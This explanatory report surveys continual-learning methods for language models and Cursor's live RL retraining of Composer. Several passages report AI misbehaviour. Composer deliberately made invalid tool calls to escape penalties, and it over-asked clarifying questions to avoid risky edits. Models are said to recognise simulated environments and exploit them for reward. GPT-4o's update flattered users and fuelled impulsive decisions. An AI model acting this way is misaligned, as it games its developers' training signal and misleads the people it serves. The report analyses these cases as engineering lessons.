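Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) build on SEAL in *Language Models Need Sleep*, but warn that repeated self-improvement may cause catastrophic forgetting, citing the SEAL paper for this risk. They add that the compute needed for fine-tuning limits SEAL to a small number of self-edits.

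*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) applies the same loop to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In principle, a self-edit could be any program, including one that collects new data or improves the agent's harness. Searching all possible programs is very hard, so both studies limit self-edits to training data and settings.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

In on-policy self-distillation, the method Patel favors, a copy of the model that sees some extra information c teaches one that doesn't. The student writes an answer y to a task x, and training reduces the difference between their predictions at each token:

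loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎))

The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer written so far. Suppose c is Monday's log and x asks for settings for a new run. The model might propose the bad combination 30% of the time without the log and 2% of the time with it (these percentages are invented). Training pushes the 30% toward 2%, so that a future copy avoids the mistake without reading the log.

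The student learns from its own answers, so its training data are on-policy. On-policy data also helped limit forgetting in the RL experiments. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and three co-authors published SDFT, a version for continual learning in which the teacher sees a worked demonstration. Behrouz and colleagues report that SDFT causes less catastrophic forgetting than standard supervised fine-tuning.

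Other versions come closer to what a research agent would need. Skill-SD gives the teacher, but not the student, a short skill that summarizes a completed session. This would turn an agent's skill files into training material. GATES samples several teacher answers and uses their agreement to decide what the student should learn, which could help when a failed experiment is hard to interpret. Online Experiential Learning extracts lessons from a deployed model's interactions, trains them into the weights and repeats the cycle. This is rolling or periodic updating, depending on how long a cycle takes.

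None of this requires a new kind of network, so a developer could add it to its existing training process fairly easily. The main doubt is whether it stays safe over many rounds. Behrouz and colleagues cite two papers in which repeated self-distillation let the teacher's privileged information leak into the student's answers or made training collapse. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who used a well-informed teacher to train three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models quickly improved at mathematics like that in the training data, but their accuracy on other kinds of problems fell by up to 40%. They had stopped expressing uncertainty as they reasoned.

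That failure would be serious in research. A teacher model that has been given Monday's log can state the experiment's result with confidence. The student may copy that confidence on Tuesday, when the outcome is unknown. Behrouz and colleagues have an interest in pointing out such failures because they are presenting a rival method, but the failures come from other groups' papers.

### Writing to a small part of the network

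Another approach limits which weights an update can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one of the 22 layers in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trained weights that remain after the context is gone. For each token, the network finds the 32 best-matching slots per memory head and combines their values.

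Training all the slots that a new fact activates still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as sentence structure. Lin's team needed a way to find the slots specific to the new fact. They borrowed a formula from document search, which gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one document but rare in others:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

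Here c(i) is how often the new batch uses slot i, |B| is the number of background batches of ordinary pretraining text (1,000 in the experiments), and n(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. If a slot receives 2% of the new batch's accesses but is used in all 1,000 background batches, its score is 0.02 × log(1001/1001) = 0. A slot that receives 0.1% of the accesses but is used in only nine background batches scores 0.001 × log(1001/10) ≈ 0.0046, so training changes this slot and not the first.

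Each value consists of 1,024 numbers, so the memory holds about a billion. An update to 500 slots changes 512,000 of them, or 0.05%.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, using a batch of paraphrases for each. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse memory updates, which taught the new facts equally well. In another test, they gave the model 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, one at a time. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could match the sparse method on the new questions, but both caused more forgetting.

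The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model with the memory layer started with better scores and each method used the optimizer that suited it best. But the sparse method also forgot less when all three used the same optimizer.

The 11% loss, though much smaller than 89%, came from learning 1,000 facts. If each further thousand facts lowered the score by the same proportion, the model would lose more than two-thirds of its original score after 10,000 facts. The loss might level off instead, and replay could reduce it.

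Existing models mostly lack such memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have already finished pretraining, which makes the method more practical for developers. On two sets of factual questions, its sparse updates caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned less and badly damaged performance on school mathematics. However, the method still stores mostly facts. A research agent also has to learn habits, such as checking an easily tested explanation before launching an expensive run. Such a habit affects many kinds of tasks, so half a million numbers tied to particular inputs may store it poorly.

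### Weights that change at different speeds

In test-time training, some weights change while the model reads its input. At each step t, the model makes a small correction based on the new text xₜ:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here ℓ is a prediction error, ∇ℓ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the learning rate. In end-to-end test-time training, the developer also trains the starting weights W₀ through these corrections, so that the network predicts well after adapting. Zweiger and colleagues describe test-time training as a temporary change, and in their puzzle experiment they applied each self-edit separately. So although test-time training alters weights in real time, it resembles in-context learning more than the lasting change that strict online learning requires.

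Google researchers have tried to make such memory last longer. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes models that update a core memory while they run, mainly to handle very long inputs. Nested Learning goes further and treats the whole network as a set of smaller learning problems inside one another. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents this as a way to reduce or completely avoid catastrophic forgetting.

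The prototype, Hope, passes information through a chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. Each block adds up its proposed weight changes and applies them after a fixed number of steps. If three blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, they change ten times, twice and once respectively over 10,000 steps. The faster blocks pick up recent details, while the slower ones retain longer-lasting knowledge. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to each input and the weights stay fixed, with nothing in between.

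IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Google's Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several alternatives, and was better than some competing models at finding a fact in a long document. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in the article that the results did not solve the problem of forgetting.

Behrouz and colleagues later explained that Hope moves knowledge to slower blocks but has no additional room for it, so it only postpones forgetting. Forgetting can return when all the blocks update at once, which would happen every 10,000 steps in this example.

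### Consolidation and dreaming

As a remedy, Behrouz and colleagues propose a regular "sleep" phase, in which the model takes in little or no new information and reorganizes what it has recently learned. The team, from Google Research and Cornell University, first made a version public in September 2025 and posted the full paper in June 2026. Google Research presented the work to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* on 27 October.

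Sleep starts with consolidation. Each block is a mixture of experts, a group of small networks with a router that selects some of them for each input. Before a fast block changes its weights and loses part of what it held, the model saves that knowledge in the next slower block:

1. The fast block calculates its update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. The slower block activates a new expert, made of two thin matrices as in LoRA.
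3. The model in its current state becomes the teacher. The student is the same model with the fast block already updated and the new expert in place. Training changes only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. The fast block applies its update and clears the temporary experts it received in earlier sleeps, and the new expert goes into service.

The rest of the student stays frozen during the third step, so the new knowledge can't overwrite the old. The lesson from Monday's collapsed run would first change the fast block. Consolidation would then train an expert in a slower block to reproduce what the model does with that lesson, before Tuesday's work changes the fast block again.

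The new expert learns partly by distillation, in which the teacher grades each token of the student's own text. This alone wasn't enough. The student had the knowledge but used it poorly, so the researchers added RL. The teacher writes a text, the student sees only the beginning and continues it, and the reward depends on how closely the continuations match:

r = γ · r_meaning + (1 − γ) · r_wording

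r_meaning is 1 if a separate reward model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. r_wording is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It falls to 0 if the number of edits exceeds a limit. If a continuation of 40 tokens needs four edits and has the right meaning, r_wording is 0.9, and with γ = 0.5 the total reward is 0.95.

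"Dreaming", an extended form of SEAL, follows consolidation. The model writes practice examples about the new material, and each router adds a randomly chosen expert to mix in unrelated knowledge. The researchers keep the examples that look most useful based on the weight changes they would cause, plus a few random ones for variety. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each remaining example and reward the examples that improve performance on a test. The model wrote 60 examples for each colored-grid puzzle, and the researchers discarded 45 of them before fine-tuning.

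### How much the sleep phase improved

Behrouz and colleagues repeated the SEAL experiment with passages and questions to test whether sleep helps a model learn facts. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model had no access to the passages.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
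| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep with dreaming and four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming. With one passage, the full method scores 17 points higher than the untrained model, and removing dreaming eliminates 13.2 of those points. Consolidation, the new part of the method, contributes much less to factual learning. With 200 passages, the full method beats SEAL by three points, or about 29 of the 974 questions. All 200 passages went into one training run, so the test doesn't measure what happens after 200 successive nights.

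On eight puzzles with five attempts at each, sleep succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80%) and SEAL in 29 (72.5%). The baseline without trained self-edits scored 10% in this paper, but Zweiger and colleagues reported 20% for a similar baseline. Differences of a few attempts are too small to rank the methods.

The evidence on forgetting comes from other tasks, which used consolidation alone. In one, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages they hadn't seen in pretraining. A model that relied on its context lost most of its gains over this sequence. Hope with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately, and more stages gave better results. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. In another task, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights sorted short texts into a growing number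 of categories, up to 150. Hope with consolidation was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and the other methods tested.

These retention results are good, but two languages are a very short sequence compared with a year of nightly updates. The paper doesn't cover work with tools, code and long experiments, or test whether the model keeps its safety training.

The design may also run out of room. Faster blocks can clear their temporary experts after passing the contents on, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass its contents. In practice, the researchers include the extra experts from the start and switch them on when needed, so the supply is limited. They could add more, or let old ones change again, which would bring back the risk of overwriting.

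When Behrouz and colleagues let the slowest block update more often, the model did worse on long documents. They think a more adaptable long-term memory retains less. If this holds in larger models, updating the slowest block every day could be worse than updating it every few weeks.

Consolidation can also improve reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO and 76.6% for on-policy self-distillation. Without the new experts, the score was 78.2%, so the extra capacity added one percentage point. Supervised fine-tuning was four times as efficient as sleep for the same number of training steps, but took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores on three mathematics tests. The time comparison would look different for agents, because running research tasks may take far longer than training.

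The team also reports nearly perfect results on a test with inputs of up to 10 million tokens, where Titans had declined sharply after about a million. These results required fine-tuning for the benchmark. Without it, all the small models, including Hope, did much worse. Such a memory might eventually replace part of an agent's large context, but finding facts in long texts is easier than learning from months of experiments.

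### Other kinds of sleep and dreaming

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) is a separate paper with almost the same title but a narrower aim. It seeks to let a model handle long tasks without an ever-growing key-value cache. An earlier version was also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*.

Their model combines attention with state-space layers, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Before clearing its cache, the model processes the recent context N times and uses a learned rule to update "fast weights" in these layers. It then continues without the original text. This "sleep" phase takes extra computation but doesn't slow the model's responses afterward.

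Lee and colleagues tested this on artificial patterns, questions that require following several links in a network, and mathematics. More passes gave better results, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning. Their method doesn't add new experts or train the model on data it generated itself, as Google's does. It addresses the computing resources a long session needs, while the Google team mainly aims to preserve old skills as the model learns new ones.

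Anthropic uses "dreaming" in yet another sense, for a feature introduced in May 2026 that reviews past sessions of customers' agents and reorganizes the agents' stored memory, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*. Customers choose how often it runs and can check the changes before they take effect.

The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an example of dreaming from research that Anthropic published on 6 November. A Claude model playing *Pokémon Red* had noted that a building was east of a mountain when it was to the west. Each time the model left the building, it proceeded as if it had already crossed the mountain, and it fell from the same ledge three times. During dreaming, it compared its notes with the full log of the session and corrected the error.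 With the corrected note, it crossed the mountain and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

The model fixed this mistake by editing a line of text. Wrong beliefs in the weights are harder to remove, but Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketing, points out that corrections are still easy with Google's method before consolidation. But if an agent consolidated every night and blamed the compact number format for a problem on Monday, the wrong explanation would already be in its weights when a colleague found on Wednesday that a software bug was the cause.

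### From small models to working agents

Behrouz and colleagues argue that a continual learner shouldn't have separate periods for training and use. But a scheduled sleep phase, in which the model stops working and updates its long-term weights, is effectively a training period. If a model slept every night, its slow blocks would change nightly, as in rolling updating, while its fast blocks would change during work, as in strict online learning. The pause would let staff test the model before it resumed work. A company could keep its service running by letting some copies sleep while others worked.

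If a developer ran thousands of copies, their fast memories would diverge during the day, as would happen under strict online learning. In its experiments, Google consolidated the memory of only one model. Self-distillation and SEAL fit a developer's current setup better because both can use logs from many copies to train a single new version.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google did not say in its October post whether it would deploy sleep or which of its models might use it, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The publication expects regular memory updates, but would consider that expectation wrong if no Google model announcement mentioned anything similar within about 18 months. That period ends around April 2028, after the deadline for the 2027 forecast. Customers can already use Anthropic's dreaming, but the published descriptions are about stored notes, not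 changes to a frontier model's weights.

One of these methods could still move from a small model to a large one within months if it worked. The table compares the scale of the experiments described here.

| Method | Largest model in these experiments | Successive updates | Retention of old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 8 billion weights, in a later study | Main scores come from single updates | Repeated self-edits may cause forgetting |
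| On-policy self-distillation | 8 billion | Repeated rounds can make training collapse | SDFT forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but other work found losses of up to 40% on unfamiliar problems |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts in one test, 1,824 passages in another | NaturalQuestions score fell by 11%, against 89% with full fine-tuning |
| Test-time training | 1 billion, in the SEAL puzzle test | Temporary changes for each puzzle | The original weights remain available |
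| Sleep, including Hope with consolidation | 8 billion | Two languages in sequence, and a growing set of text categories | Nearly matched its scores from learning each language separately |

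## Models already retrained on live use every few hours

The newer learning methods have mostly stayed in small experiments, but Cursor already uses ordinary RL to retrain its coding agent, Composer, on how customers respond to its work. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. This is the closest public precedent for the daily retraining in Kokotajlo's forecast, though Composer writes software for customers and doesn't do AI research.

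### When to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its small model for suggesting code edits. A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. Tab gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

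0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so training pushes Tab to show suggestions only above that level.

The training uses a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action. ∇J(θ) is the change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest. The average E is correct only if the actions came from the version with weights θ. After one update, all the logs come from an older version, so Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect fresh data before the next update. In September 2025, deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle would cover 25 to 33 million requests.

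The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would have barely changed for the same amount of use. Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful but much simpler than learning a job.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is much larger than Tab, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor updates it:

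1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
2. The training system calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting data from it.

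This is rolling updating, and no copy of Composer changes its own weights as it works.

Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments. These can imitate a computer well but not the person giving the instructions, so Cursor also wants to learn from real use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2 at Cursor, said the simulated computer has to be as realistic as possible because models sometimes recognize a fake environment and try tricks there to get a better reward.

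Live use gives a noisier training signal than simulation. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but with a real user the model gets only one attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the reward is the same whether the model found a clever solution to a hard task or a routine one to an easy task. Cursor needs very large batches to average out this noise.

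Live training also waits for fresh data between updates, which Cassano said leaves chips unused for long periods. If each five-hour cycle produces one update, Cursor can make at most five a day. In its simulated training, a step takes 5 to 15 minutes, which allows roughly 100 to 300 steps a day. Customers also won't keep using a bad model, so live training can only improve one that is already good. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top".

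### How much Composer improved

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The test was in Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay in responding) | −10.3% |

The improvement in quality is small, and these are Cursor's own figures. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates it took or whether the same computing power would have achieved more in simulation. The first two measures also resemble the user responses that Cursor turns into rewards, so they may overstate how much the model improved at programming in general. Still, the updates slightly improved a working product without an obvious loss elsewhere, and occasional gains of a few percent could be worthwhile for a company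 with thousands of agents.

Composer's size makes the result more relevant to frontier developers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 build on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Kimi K2.5 has 130 times as many total weights as the 8-billion-weight models used in most of the larger experiments on new learning methods. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base.

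The published A/B test used the earlier Composer 1.5, so its percentages don't necessarily apply to the Kimi-based versions. But in the interview about Composer 2, Cassano said Cursor was updating its model from live use every few hours, which suggests the cycle also worked at this scale.

Cursor also used one of the newer methods to train Composer 2.5, a commercial model with a trillion weights. When the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point in the session listing the available tools. It then trains the model to respond without the hint as it does with it, much like the on-policy self-distillation that Patel favors. The Indian Express describes this as part of the RL training before release, so it isn't evidence that the method works on live sessions or over hundreds of nightly rounds.

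### Two ways to avoid a bad score

RL can teach a model to raise its score without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. With live training, anything between the user's action and the final reward, including the code that collects and filters the data, can contain a loophole. Jackson and colleagues found two such loopholes.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also earns −1, it scores worse than the average of −0.6 for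 a real attempt.

A research company could easily make the same mistake. It might remove crashed experiments from the training data, assuming that hardware problems caused the crashes. The agent could then learn to crash runs that were heading for a disappointing result.

The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, because Cursor wants the agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize it, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

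They argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because customers trying to finish their work will notice. Each exploit then serves as a bug report. That seems right for a fault like asking too many questions, but it is less reassuring if users like the fault.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, became sycophantic in April 2025. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

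The new version combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

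OpenAI launched the update after the standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The A/B test wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem.

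OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later decided that behavior problems such as deception and unreliability could block a release, and said it would add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o periodically and had made five major updates since launching it almost a year earlier. In the two days it took to recognize the flattery problem, a five-hour cycle could have produced nine or ten more versions, each trained on users' responses to the one before. If users kept rewarding flattery, the model might have become more flattering with each version.

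Cursor has some protection from this because a programmer who enjoys a compliment will still delete an edit that breaks the program. Research agents have less of this protection. An experiment can contradict an agent's prediction, but if staff rate its written reports, training might reward an encouraging summary of a weak result. The danger increases when [the value of the work takes months to emerge](#).

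### Training while agents are still working

Cursor's live cycle keeps its data fresh by waiting for new data to come in, but that much idle time would be too wasteful in its large simulated training runs. In these runs, copies of the model complete entire coding sessions, a scoring procedure grades them, and a trainer updates the weights. In the simplest method, the trainer waits five or ten minutes while the copies work, then the copies wait for the trainer. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that this leaves half the capacity idle.

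Asynchronous RL, also called pipeline RL, keeps both the agents and the trainer busy. Agents start new sessions with the latest weights they have, and the trainer learns from sessions as they finish. By the time a long session ends, the trainer may have updated the weights several times, so the session's data are stale. Dzhulgakov thought this might make the updates a few percent worse, a loss far smaller than the gain from using all the chips.

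A full copy of Composer 2's weights takes up about a terabyte, and updates had to reach agents running on four clusters thousands of miles from the trainer. A single training step leaves many of the weights unchanged, so sending only the differences cuts the data to about a twentieth, and the transfer usually takes less than a minute. The servers running the agents then pause for around 30 seconds to load the new weights. Cursor uses the same technology to deliver its live updates, so replacing a trillion-weight model every few hours need not interrupt the service for long.

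If the server loads new weights between two steps of a session, the agent finishes the task with different weights from those it started with. The new weights were trained on other sessions that had already finished, so this isn't strict online learning, in which the agent would learn from its own latest step. In Cursor's simulated runs, all of this happens before customers use the model.

### Correcting for an older version

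Developers can partly correct for stale data by giving each recorded action a different weight in the calculation. Let π_old be the version that produced the data and π_new the version in training. For an action a in situation s, the correction is the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Multiplying each reward by ρ makes the average over old data equal to the average that the new version would get in the same situations:

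Σ π_old(a | s) · ρ · R(s, a) = Σ π_new(a | s) · R(s, a)

Actions that the new version takes more often than the old one count for more. The equation holds only if the old version had some chance of taking every action the new one takes. If the old version never ran a short check before a long experiment, reweighting its data by any ratio can't show how well such checks work.

Rare actions can make estimates unreliable even when the ratio exists. Suppose the old agent ran a short check in 1% of its sessions, and the new one does so in 40%. Among 1,000 old sessions, about ten contain a check, and each counts 40 times. The other 990 count about 0.6 times each. The ten sessions with a check therefore make up 40% of the total weight, and two lucky successes among them could lead the trainer to greatly overestimate the check's value.

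Long tasks make this much worse, because the correction for an entire session is the product of the ratios for all its choices:

ρ_session = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

The product of 1,000 ratios is about 21,000 if each is 1.01, but about 0.00004 if each is 0.99, so a few sessions dominate the average.

A simple example shows how quickly old data lose their value. At every step, the old version chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new version chooses one of them 55% of the time. The ratios of new to old probabilities are 1.1 and 0.9, and the average of their squares is (1.21 + 0.81) / 2 = 1.01. After T independent choices, N old sessions are worth only about N / 1.01ᵀ fresh ones. If the new version chooses one action 60% of the time, they are worth about N / 1.04ᵀ.

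| Choices per session | Value of 10,000 old sessions after a shift to 55% | After a shift to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,053 fresh sessions | 6,756 |
| 100 | 3,697 | 198 |
| 500 | 69 | Less than one |

These numbers aren't predictions, because some of a real agent's choices matter much more than others and most of its tokens hardly change between versions. But doubling the drift does far more than double the damage.

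Developers usually avoid multiplying the ratios by correcting each token separately and limiting its ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This keeps training stable but deliberately leaves the correction incomplete. A ratio of 40 becomes 1.2, so the data still mostly reflect what the old version did. The method also ignores that the new version might have reached a different situation by that point in the task. It works well when the versions differ only slightly and becomes less accurate as the difference grows.

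Even with no drift, the ratios are slightly wrong. The trainer recalculates the probability of each recorded token, and computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Composer 2, a tiny difference may lead the router to select expert 9 instead of expert 7. The trainer would then change an expert that played no part in the original action. Cursor and Fireworks largely prevent this by recording which experts the agent used and making the trainer use them too. Making every calculation match exactly would slow the system to a half or a third of its speed, so they remove most of the difference instead, which slows it by a few percent.

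### A 48-hour task under a five-hour cycle

Cursor could use a five-hour cycle because Composer usually got a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a research agent worked on a 48-hour task, a developer on the same schedule would deploy nine or ten new versions before the task ended (48 / 5 = 9.6).

The developer could keep the agent on its original version throughout. The whole record would then be nine or ten versions old when the reward arrived. The developer would also need to run ten or eleven versions side by side, because agents that started just five hours apart would need different weights. By Patel's figure, one set of weights needs 2,400 simultaneous requests to be used efficiently, so ten sets would need about 24,000.

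Alternatively, the agent could switch to each new version as it came out. Every agent would then share the latest weights, and the record would be only about five versions old on average, since it would include work from the last few hours. But ten or eleven versions would have contributed to a single result. If the project failed because of a bad decision in the third hour, the trainer would have to trace the failure to the version from two days ago, rather than to the later versions that continued its work.

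Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its retraining cycle as its agents take on longer tasks. At the time of the interview, the company was still trying to shorten it, because shorter cycles made training more stable. Jackson and colleagues think longer tasks will bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

A developer can update a model daily even if each task takes 48 hours, because it doesn't have to wait for every task to finish before the next update. If agents start new projects every day, some will also finish every day, and a nightly update can use those. Each finished project would have started about two model versions earlier, compared with ten on Cursor's schedule, so the daily schedule in the 2027 forecast is easier in this respect.

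A task that lasts about ten days would span as many versions of the agent under a daily cycle as the 48-hour task does under Cursor's, and a task of several weeks would span at least twice as many. But the number of versions matters less than how much the agent's behavior has changed, and two large nightly updates could change it as much as ten small ones. A developer could limit the size of each update, but the agent would then learn less each night. The developer could also train the agent on parts of a project before the project ends, if there were a reliable way to score them.

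### After SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) wrote that it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. Cursor had already begun building larger models with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* had reported that the first model Cursor helped train from scratch would be similar in size to Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models and use 10 to 20 times as much compute as Cursor's previous models.

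This was probably Grok 4.5, the first model the two companies trained together. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, they started with a new base model and continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. So the data reached a larger model, but training a new release on stored data is periodic updating rather than continuous training.

No public statement establishes whether the Grok models were also trained on the five-hour cycle. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and a longer RL run with harder problems, many of which take hours to complete. It doesn't mention real-time RL, but this is weak evidence that SpaceXAI didn't use it, since a product announcement needn't describe every part of the training. However, a five-hour cycle is least suitable for long tasks, so SpaceXAI may have had a technical reason not to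 use it.

Cursor may have kept retraining its smaller models on live use. When it released Grok 4.5, Cursor said it would continue to offer Composer 2.5 and release further models of that size. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that the Cursor product became Grok Build on 30 November, which puts the Grok models and the software that collected Composer's feedback under one name. SpaceXAI therefore has the users, engineers and chips to try rolling updates on a frontier model. To update research agents this way, it would also need a way to score work that nobody accepts or rejects within an hour.

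## Whether research work gives enough feedback to train on

Cursor can retrain Composer every few hours because users usually respond to an edit within an hour. A research agent running a two-day experiment has to wait two days for the result, and its developer may not know for months whether the experiment was worth running. The developer could still update the weights every night, but could train only on the results that had come in by then.

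Late rewards are a normal part of RL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the field as the study of "learning under delayed consequences". A chess program may get no signal until move 60 that move 12 was a mistake. It can still learn because it can play millions of games and the rules determine who won each one. A research agent completes far fewer projects, and often no rule determines whether a project succeeded.

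### One grade for thousands of decisions

Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which actions earned a reward. In the simplest form of RL, every action in a session gets the same grade:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

R is the reward for the whole session, and b is the average reward for similar sessions. The sum covers every action aₜ, from the first file the agent opened to the last line of its report. If R is higher than b, training makes all of these actions more likely, including the pointless ones. Useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures, so the errors in assigning credit average out, but only over many sessions.

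A rough calculation shows how many sessions this can take. Suppose that about half of all projects succeed, and that agents run a short check before the main experiment in half of them. If the check raises the chance of success by δ, the difference will reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about

N = 4 / δ²

projects. That is 400 projects if the check adds ten percentage points and 40,000 if it adds one. If agents run the check in only 1% of projects, they need about 25 times as many. The same projects can provide evidence about many actions at once, so RL doesn't need a separate set for each.

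People need far fewer examples because they can often reason back from a failure to its cause. Greenblatt counted this ability as part of sample efficiency in his comment on Patel's 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. If an agent reads the log of Monday's collapsed run and correctly identifies the number format as the cause, it has learned in a minute what might take hundreds of runs with the method above.

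### Checking a result and repeating an attempt

AI companies are betting that RL on millions of tasks with checkable results will produce general problem-solving skills. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

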